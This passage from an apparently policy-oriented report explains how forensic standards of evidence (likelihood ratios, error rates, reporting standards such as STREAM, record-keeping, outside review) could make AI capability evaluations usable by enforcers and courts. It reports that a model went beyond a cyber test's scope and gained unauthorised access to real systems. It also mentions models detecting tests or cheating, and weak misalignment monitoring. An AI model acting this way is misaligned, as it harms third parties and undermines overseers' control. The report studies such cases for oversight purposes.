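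PCAST wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to carry out such assessments because it had no stake in the outcome. PCAST also said NIST should have no regulatory responsibilities for forensic science. To show why independence matters, it pointed to a Justice Department document that defended hair comparison as valid and reliable. The document cited an FBI study in which DNA tests had contradicted 9 of 80 microscopic matches. AISI is also separate from Britain's regulators, but AI developers, who do have a stake, still produce much of the evidence about their models.

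### The likelihood ratio

An error rate describes a method in general, but a court wants to know how much one finding should change its view of the case. Many forensic scientists answer with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if A is true) ÷ P(evidence if B is true)

To use it, a decision-maker starts with the odds of A against B before hearing the evidence, called the prior odds, and multiplies:

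odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 1,001 people could have left a bloodstain, and nothing but blood type distinguishes the suspect from the other 1,000, the prior odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 1,000. The blood is of a type that 1 person in 1,000 has, and the suspect has it. This match is certain if the suspect left the stain and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if someone else did, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance that the suspect left the stain. Counting people gives the same result, because about one of the other 1,000 will also have that blood type, which leaves two candidates.

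A juror who hears "1 in 1,000" may conclude that there is a 99.9% chance that the suspect left the stain. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is not the source with the probability that the suspect is not the source. If other evidence had narrowed the field to 11 people, the prior odds would be 1 to 10 and the same blood test would raise the chance to 99%. The examiner cannot know what the rest of the evidence shows, so NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* explains that the examiner should assess the value of the findings and not give an opinion on which hypothesis is true.

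PCAST's error rates also limit how large a ratio can be. If fingerprint examiners never missed a true match but wrongly declared a match once in 24 comparisons, a declared match would have a likelihood ratio of 24. With one false match in 604 comparisons, the ratio would be 604. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the chance that the suspect left the print would be about 2% in the first case and 38% in the second. This calculation treats all declared matches alike, but a clear print deserves more weight than a smudged one.

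### From numbers to phrases

Many laboratories turn the ratio into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which has more than 60 member laboratories, recommends likelihood ratios in a guideline, and ENFSI (2016) explains the approach to lawyers in a separate primer. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) notes that the institute had used the approach in all its work since 2010. A typical Dutch report says that the findings are "much more probable" under one hypothesis than under the other. The example scale in ENFSI's guideline expresses the ratio as a degree of support:

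| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

On this scale, the blood test in the example provides strong support for the hypothesis that the suspect left the stain, although the hypothesis has only a 50% chance of being true. A reader who takes "strong support" to mean "probably true" commits the prosecutor's fallacy, even if the report gives no numbers. The phrases also hide large differences, since ratios of 11,000 and 900,000 get the same label. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, see benefits in such scales but do not treat words as a replacement for numbers.

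An examiner who is unsure exactly how strong the evidence is can give a range. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibres that provide between 10 and 100 times more support for an activity having happened in the living room than in the bedroom. The range shows the reader how uncertain the estimate is, which a single figure or phrase would not.

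### R v T and thin data

In the murder case *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal considered what an examiner may say when little data supports a likelihood ratio. A footwear examiner had told the jury that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the defendant's Nike trainers had made the marks at the scene. In *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012), the legal scholar David Kaye describes how the examiner assigned ratios of 5 to the pattern, 10 to the size, 2 to the wear and 1 to the damage, then multiplied them to get 100. The jury did not hear this calculation.

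The Open University criticises the last of those values in its teaching material on the case. The marks seemed to show damage that the trainers did not have, which should have counted in the defendant's favour and produced a ratio below 1. Nobody at the trial could have challenged the examiner's choice without knowing about it.

The court overturned the conviction. According to LCCSA's *R v T (2010)* (2010), it ruled that the available statistics on footwear were not reliable enough for an expert to base an opinion on mathematical formulae. An examiner could still go beyond saying that a shoe could or could not have made a mark. But according to the case summary *T, Regina v*, the examiner then had to say that the view was subjective and based on experience, explain the factors behind it, and avoid the word "scientific".

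The judgment dismayed many forensic scientists. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a response in *Science & Justice*, warned that parts of it could harm the field, and followed a position statement signed by many scientists, statisticians and lawyers. Their concern is understandable because an expert who says "moderate support" from experience must also have some idea of how common the shoe is, and leaving out the arithmetic does not make that idea more accurate. The year after that judgment, in *R v South*, the same court allowed an expert to give the verbal equivalent of a ratio. Kaye comments in *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) that a witness could even state how probable it was that a shoe had made the mark, so long as this was a personal judgement not based on systematically collected data.

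The English approach is therefore hard to reconcile with the FBI's hair review, which counted appeals to experience as errors. But the court had good reason to distrust the calculation in *R v T*. Multiplying four rough guesses produces a number that looks more precise than any of them, and the jury had no chance to question the guesses. Requiring the expert to disclose the inputs and their uncertainty would have solved much of this problem without discarding the ratio.

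### What lay people make of the wording

*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some participants saw the strength of the evidence stated as a number, and others saw its verbal equivalent. According to the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors who saw a ratio of 4.5, which slightly favours guilt, thought the defendant a little more likely to be guilty than before. Those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited" thought the defendant less likely to be guilty.

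Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. One explanation is that people expect a prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so they take weak evidence as a sign that there is nothing better. Another is that participants read "weak support for guilt" as "guilt is improbable", again confusing the strength of evidence with the probability of a hypothesis. If the second explanation is right, changing the adjective will not help much unless readers understand what it describes.

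In a later experiment, 404 students and online participants read a summary of a burglary trial in which the expert presented the evidence as a number, a phrase, a table or a visual scale. Numbers came closest to producing the change of belief the expert intended, and were the most resistant to the weak evidence effect. Phrases also did badly in *Perception problems of the verbal scale*, in which 400 volunteers rated the strength of expressions from mock expert statements and seriously misunderstood the scale.

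Numbers do not always convey the strength of evidence, though. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested 541 people recruited online. With DNA evidence, participants' verdicts reflected its strength however the expert expressed it. With shoeprints, verdicts reflected the strength only when the expert said how often a random person's shoe would match, not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio or its verbal equivalent. Participants' existing beliefs about DNA and shoeprints seem to have affected their verdicts, and readers' beliefs about AI may likewise affect how they judge evaluation findings.

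These experiments probably exaggerate the difficulty for an enforcer. An agency lawyer has more time than an online volunteer and can telephone the evaluator. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) also notes that most earlier studies never explained to participants what a likelihood ratio means. Still, an evaluator who writes that there is "limited evidence" of uplift should expect some readers to be reassured, even if the finding should slightly increase their concern.

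### Applying the method to AI tests

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an AI evaluator would first have to choose two hypotheses that each give a probability for the test result, such as two success rates. "The model is dangerous" and "the model is safe" are too vague. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's Zero Energy network. If its true success rate there is 90%, the chance of 12 straight successes is about 28%. If the rate is 50%, the chance is 1 in 4,096. The ratio of the two chances is about 1,160, which is strong support for 90% over 50%. If the rival hypothesis is 80%, however, the ratio is only about 4, which is weak support. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to name both hypotheses, and an interested party could make the evidence look stronger or weaker by its choice of rival.

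An enforcer may also need to know whether the model succeeded through real ability or through a flaw in the test. A high score on a benchmark whose answers have leaked is about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it cannot show which explanation is right. The record of a run can be much more informative. For example, the tools that the models built during the Zero Energy test are far more probable if they had the ability than if they had stumbled on an answer.

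Evaluators can estimate the likelihood ratio for a failed test by using a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends. If their procedure finds the ability nine times in ten in models known to have it, a new model with the ability has a 10% chance of failing, while one without it will almost certainly fail. A failure is therefore about 10 times as likely if the ability is absent. If the procedure works only three times in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a failure is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. PCAST concentrated on false positives because a false match can send an innocent person to prison. In AI testing, missing an ability can be the more dangerous error, so evaluators need to measure both false positives and false negatives.

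The error rates could come from a black-box study of the evaluators. Researchers would give several testing teams a set of models, some trained to have an ability and some without it, without saying which were which, and count the false alarms and misses. It would be hard to find enough models and to be sure which ones have the ability. Researchers can train a model to have an ability and confirm it by demonstration, but as the zero-success bound shows, it is much harder to confirm that a model lacks one. Matching the FBI fingerprint study's upper bound of 1 in 306 would take more than 900 assessments of models without the ability, with no false alarms. Small models would be cheap enough for that, but the error rates might not carry over to the most advanced systems.

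PCAST's distinction between objective and subjective methods suggests that different AI evaluations need different checks. A cyber range with automatic scoring is fairly objective, so testers can check its steps one by one, including whether a model can obtain the target without carrying out the attack. Expert red-teaming depends much more on the tester's skill, so it needs a black-box study. The same organisation might therefore have reliable error rates for one method and none for the other.

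Frequent model releases make both kinds of validation harder to keep up to date. A developer may release several models while researchers are still designing a study, whereas fingerprints do not change between a validation study and a trial. A newer model may detect that it is being tested, exploit a flaw that earlier models did not, or need different tools to show its full ability. Under PCAST's approach, an error rate from older models would apply to a new one only if the evaluator could show that the models were similar in the ways that affect the test. Evaluators could repeat a small part of the validation for each release. For example, they could train a version of the new model to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability, then check whether the usual procedure finds it. If the procedure succeeded in all of 20 such checks, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. That is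 a rough error rate by forensic standards, but it would give an enforcer some basis for deciding how much weight to put on a failed test.

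## Writing a report that a non-specialist can use and check

An enforcer can use an error rate only if the evaluator includes it in the report. The lawyer or inspector who receives the report may have nobody in the office to ask about the test, and the company's experts will later search the report for gaps. The evaluator has to include enough detail for the lawyer or inspector to use the finding and for the company's experts to check it.

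*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists in detail what such a report needs. It is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its designers started from common gaps in the reports that AI companies publish about their models, then revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a grader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each. Most of the criteria would also suit tests of other abilities.

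### What the report has to contain

The evaluator starts by stating the question the evaluation was meant to answer. Under STREAM, that means naming the ability and the threat behind it, including the type of attacker and the route to harm. In the standard's sample text, the attacker is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. An inspector can use a description this specific, but a report that says only "The model has concerning biology skills" leaves the inspector to guess whether the worry is a student or a government laboratory.

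The evaluator should also say, preferably before running the test, which scores would count for or against the ability, because a lawyer cannot tell this from the score alone. In the sample, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill. Failed tests are usually the weaker evidence, but the imaginary testers in the sample believe that their test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it is unlikely to manage that work.

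The next item is the exact model version, because a company may change a model many times under one name. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the tested version was identical to the public one and, if not, how much their abilities differ. An enforcer needs this to know whether the finding applies to the product customers were using on the date in question.

The report should then state the test conditions: which safeguards were active, what tools and how much computing the model had, and how hard the testers tried to get round refusals. These conditions can change a score considerably. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing and the best of five attempts. Testing a version without safeguards does not always give the upper estimate. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored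 higher on two tests, possibly because the training that removed the refusals had also damaged the model's abilities.

A score also needs a baseline, usually the performance of people on the same test. "Expert" could mean a professor of virology or a graduate in a neighbouring field, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them. If the people took a shorter or easier test than the model did, the evaluator should say so in the report.

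The evaluator should report each result with a range and the number of runs behind it. When comparing two results, the evaluator should also report the difference and its range, because even a careful non-specialist can go wrong comparing two intervals by eye. In the STREAM example, the model averages 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and the human experts average 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). The intervals overlap slightly, so a lawyer might conclude that the test found no real difference. But if both figures came from the same test, the difference would be 14.7 points, with an interval from roughly 3 to 26, which excludes zero.

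The report should end with its limits and what would change its conclusion. STREAM has a criterion for these "falsification" conditions, which also covers whether the evaluator registered them in advance. Other criteria cover how long people had to interpret the results before the model's release and any notable disagreements over what the results meant, both of which a lawyer expecting a challenge will want to know about.

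All of this has to be in one document. STREAM gives a report no credit for a baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule suits an agency, whose staff may not know the paper exists.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can get full marks as long as an outside reviewer could see the flaws. An office without such a reviewer gains less from the standard. McCaslin and colleagues chose their expert advisers for experience with transparency standards, chemical and biological tests, or misuse research, but not for experience enforcing the law.

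### Plain-language fields

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help readers with less time and less training. Its online tool gathers published test results and shows the same record in two views. The research view has the technical settings, and the summary view is for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. The summary view has three fixed fields for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat, and its intended use. If settings are missing, the research view lists them, while the summary view has a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

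The design draws on a review of 52 papers and on interviews held between February and April 2026. The paper reports 12 interviews in some places and 10 in others, and lists 12 participants. Five of them are policy stakeholders: three work on evaluations in government agencies, one assists a member of the European Parliament, and one heads policy at a non-profit. All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details.

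This is decent evidence that some policy staff want a short summary, but much weaker evidence that the three fields would help an enforcer reach the right decision. None of the listed participants enforces the law, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The participants mostly liked the tool, but a systematic test of whether readers understand it is still to come. That test is worth running because, in the research on verbal scales, readers misunderstood phrases that experts had thought clear.

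The three fields also describe only the benchmark, not the particular result. An enforcer would learn what a test is for, but would still need to know which version of the model was tested and under what conditions. Very often nobody has published this information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained on average none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them.

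Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sample size. But chance cannot explain others, such as the scores of 20.9% and 61.8% that two organisations gave for a Llama 3.2 model on the same benchmark. This collection consists mostly of general benchmarks, so the percentages may not hold for dangerous-capability evaluations. Still, an agency that finds one impressive score online should assume that nobody else has checked it.

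### Assumptions and item-level data

Every step from a score to a claim rests on assumptions that an evaluator may no longer notice after years of working with them. One proposal is to require evaluators to declare and justify each important assumption. STREAM's sample text does this for its assumption that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for novices. If the real barrier were getting the materials, a high score on laboratory questions would matter much less. A useful declaration states the assumption, the reason for believing it, and what happens to the conclusion if it is wrong.

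Declared assumptions help a non-specialist more than most technical detail does, because many of them concern ordinary facts. Investigators without a background in machine learning can find out whether customers could obtain a version of the model without safeguards, or whether a company limits the number of attempts, as long as they know that the conclusion depends on these facts.

A second proposal is to release item-level data, meaning a record of the prompt, the model's response and the mark for every question or task. Two models could each solve 20 of 40 tasks, one solving all the easy tasks and the other all the hard ones, and a reader who saw only "50%" could not tell them apart. In STREAM's sample text, about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use. With item-level data, someone could remove those questions and recalculate the score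 in minutes. The company's expert could do the same, and any argument would then be about particular questions. Reuel and colleagues already draw on a shared format, Every Eval Ever, that can store results item by item.

If the evaluator published all the questions and answers, future models might train on the questions, which would spoil the test, and some of the answers could help an attacker. STREAM accepts one sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out. The evaluator could give the enforcer the complete set in confidence and publish only the scores.

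### One result, written badly and well

Suppose an institute tests Corvid 3, an invented chatbot, because a consumer agency wants to know whether it helps untrained people break into online accounts. A bad summary might read:

> Corvid 3 demonstrates significant offensive cyber uplift. In rigorous testing, users were three times as likely to compromise an account with the model (p < 0.01). The findings are consistent with a High capability classification, although the usual limitations apply and we cannot rule out greater capability. They warrant urgent regulatory attention.

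The agency could do almost nothing with this summary, even if every sentence in it is defensible. It gives "three times" without the underlying success rates. The p-value means that a gap this large would be rare if the chatbot made no difference, but a reader can easily mistake it for the size of the effect. The summary also omits whose scale "High" comes from, which version the institute tested, and whether the safeguards were on. Its last sentence makes a decision that belongs to the agency.

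The same result could fill half a page like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Corvid 3 help people with no security training take over a customer's account at an online shop? |
| Result | In our test, yes. With the chatbot and web search, 18 of 50 people succeeded (36%). With web search alone, 6 of 50 did (12%). |
| Uncertainty | The difference is 24 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is 8 to 40 points (95% confidence). |
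| Version | Build of 14 October 2026, with all safeguards on. Customers had this build from 20 October to 18 November. |
| Conditions | We assigned people to the two groups at random and gave each person four hours to attack a simulated shop. |
| Main assumption | Our shop is about as hard to attack as a real small retailer. Two outside security firms agreed. If real shops are harder, the chatbot may help less. |
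| Main caveat | Two people with the chatbot succeeded through a fault in our shop. If we count them as failures, the difference is 20 points (4 to 36). |
| Not tested | Skilled attackers, larger companies, and builds after 18 November. We do not know whether anyone has used the chatbot this way in real life. |
| What would change our view | Before the test, we undertook to withdraw a positive finding if a repeat with 200 people in each group showed a difference below 5 points. |
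| Records | We hold the complete logs and will provide them to the agency on request. |

A lawyer can trace most of these entries to a log, a date or a witness. The summary also avoids words such as "significant", which has a different meaning in statistics than in everyday use.

### Records that outlast the model

By the time an agency opens a case, the company may have replaced the model several times. Someone who wants to check the original finding can rerun the test or re-examine the records of the first run.

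The test can be repeated only if the developer still has the old version of the model. An evaluator who accessed the model through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, never had a copy, so the testing agreement should require the developer to keep one for a fixed period. The evaluator must also have kept the prompts, supporting software and settings. The result will still not be identical, because a model's answers vary at random. If the success rate was 36% the first time, a repeat should give a rate near 36%, and the confidence interval shows how near.

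If the old version is gone, the claim can still be checked against the logs of the original runs. In August 2026 AISI reported that the model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test in 9 of 43 runs and had affected real people and organisations. AISI had kept the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, reanalyses the behaviour in those nine runs.

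Anthropic had more trouble with other tests of its models, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across another set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious.

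In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A record of the test plan would have misled anyone who relied on it. Evaluators need to log both the intended settings and those actually in force during the run.

Evaluators also need to record who handled the files. If the company later claims that someone altered a transcript, the agency will have to show who exported it, who edited it and why. As a simple precaution, evaluators can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, on the day of the test and lodge it with a third party. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. The hash cannot show that the original log was accurate, so evaluators still need a witness who can explain how the system recorded it.

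### What a second reader can confirm

An enforcer who cannot judge a report can ask another specialist to read it. The second reader may catch simple mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR also doubted that the survey could support much of a conclusion, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

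METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. An agency should therefore ask a reviewer separately whether the company's conclusion is right and whether the company's report supports it.

In August Anthropic published a new *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form. In one section, the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section in October. The reviewers had the company's internal version but no other access, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

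The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. An enforcer should notice that difference, because the reassurance may not hold for the next, more capable model. The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

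Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they could check whether its argument was coherent and whether the evidence it cited was enough to support its conclusion. They could not check that evidence against the company's own data. They did see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When a company hands over a redacted report, the agency should ask for the full one or, failing that, for a reviewer's opinion on whether the missing parts matter.

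*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the same risk report said AI was "not yet" speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the effect might plausibly exceed 2. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

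### How much access evaluators get

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how widely an evaluator's access can vary. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage and received other materials. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, with some tests of its own. METR had the deepest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks on that assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

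| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | API access for 10 business days with the model's reasoning visible, 212 benchmark scores, a completed questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final text |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions |
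| November, research speed | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

With deeper access, METR knew far more in November than it had in October, but it could publish less of its evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table would show an enforcer which items were missing, and the enforcer may have the power to demand them.

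Shallow access mainly makes evaluators miss abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. Short access also leaves less time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that the test never produces a false alarm. If an evaluator with full access would detect the ability nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If an evaluator with shallow access would detect it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 33%. Both reports could contain the sentence "we found no evidence of the ability", so a reader needs to know what access the evaluator had.

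Shallow access can also cause false alarms, because an evaluator who sees only final answers may not notice that a model cheated. Visible reasoning or a complete log may reveal the cheating. When the developer supplies most of the data, any mistake in it will affect both the developer's opinion and the second opinion. We still have to rely on judgement to estimate how much each level of access changes the error rates. Researchers could measure this with a black-box study in which the testing teams had different levels of access.

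### Findings too dangerous to publish

Sometimes the evidence would help an attacker. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

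They did not name the affected algorithms either, so an outside expert has almost nothing to check. But a non-specialist can still act on the statement. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, because those standards rest on different mathematics. A financial supervisor could press banks to adopt the new standards without learning what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

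The seriousness of the problem was harder to convey. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes two official notices that appeared on 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but Reuters could not at first reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Readers who cannot see the evidence have only the wording to go on, so the bodies that have seen it should agree on one description of who is at risk and how soon.

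When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement would be most useful if it listed what the third party had checked. For example, "we repeated the attack on our own equipment" is much stronger than "we have seen the evidence". An enforcer with the right clearance could then read the restricted file, under confidentiality rules that differ between jurisdictions.

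Outsiders still cannot check some claims in the December statement. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. An agency would need the dated logs to check that claim.

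## Matching a test result to the elements of a legal violation

A lawyer with a well-written report must still identify a law that someone has broken. The laws that apply to AI developers mostly concern conduct: failing to assess or reduce a risk, breaking a published framework, failing to report an incident, or misleading people. Few make it illegal for a model to have a particular ability. A test result therefore rarely proves more than one or two elements of a violation. Most of the other elements concern what the company knew, promised and did.

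### Four sets of duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. An outside test can show that a provider missed an ability. To use this as evidence of a poor evaluation, an enforcer must also show that suitable methods existed when the provider did its testing. A test with the safeguards off cannot show whether the provider mitigated the risk. To impose a fine, the European Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

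The central term in California's SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

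Under this definition, a cyberattack counts if the model acts alone, but may not count if a criminal directs the model step by step. A test of an autonomous model, such as AISI's Zero Energy test, is therefore more relevant to this part of the law than a study of how much a model helps human hackers. For weapons, help to a human does count, but the law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. An uplift study in which the comparison group has a search engine can help show whether that exclusion applies.

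A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue.

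New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company can have breached it yet. The amended act largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, so a lawyer will need a precise record of when the company's staff learned of it. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Capability tests would have mattered much more under that ban, which the amendments removed.

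US consumer law is older and broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. States have similar laws. Four of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI allege deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

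| Duty | What a test can help to prove | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk (EU) | The model has the ability, or its safeguards fail under attack | What the provider tested, what it did about the results, and whether it was at least negligent |
| Follow the published framework (California, and New York from 2027) | The model has reached a threshold in the framework | What the company promised, when it knew about the result, and whether it took the promised steps |
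| Report a critical safety incident (California, and New York from 2027) | The model was capable of what the logs appear to show | What harm occurred and when the company discovered the incident |
| Avoid misleading people (US consumer law) | A claim about the product is false | Who received the claim, whether it mattered to them, and what basis the company had for it |

### From a "Critical" result to a breach

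Suppose California's attorney general wants to know whether OpenAI broke SB 53 in developing and releasing GPT-6 Astra. The model's capability is easy to establish because OpenAI has conceded it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

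The attorney general would then have to identify the promise that OpenAI might have broken. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. But OpenAI names a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), as its framework under SB 53. In that document, OpenAI defines the highest cyber tier in almost the same way as Critical, but it does not promise to halt development. It promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection.

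OpenAI also writes in the newer document that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". The attorney general could argue that this makes the promise to halt legally binding. OpenAI could answer that the same passage describes the older framework as going beyond legal requirements in some situations. More capability testing would not resolve this disagreement.

If the promise is binding, dates become important. OpenAI's own announcements provide several.

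| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and was pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | The duty to halt may have begun |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while many other tasks and its largest planned run remained on hold | Development had slowed but not stopped |
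| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Suitable standards should have existed by then |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical | OpenAI could no longer dispute the capability |
| 3 September | Released Astra | The safeguards had to be good enough for public use |

On a strict reading, "halt" means stop, so any Astra training in August before the standards were ready would break the promise. OpenAI could reply that it only had to "specify" the standards, which may mean writing them down rather than finishing the security work. It could also argue that being unable to rule out the Critical level, as *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts it, is not the same as reaching it. The second argument is weaker, because OpenAI writes in the newer framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when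 it could not rule this out.

To choose between these accounts, the attorney general would need the date OpenAI approved the standards and the logs of the training that continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses in general terms but does not list each run. Minutes of the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, would also help show who knew what and when.

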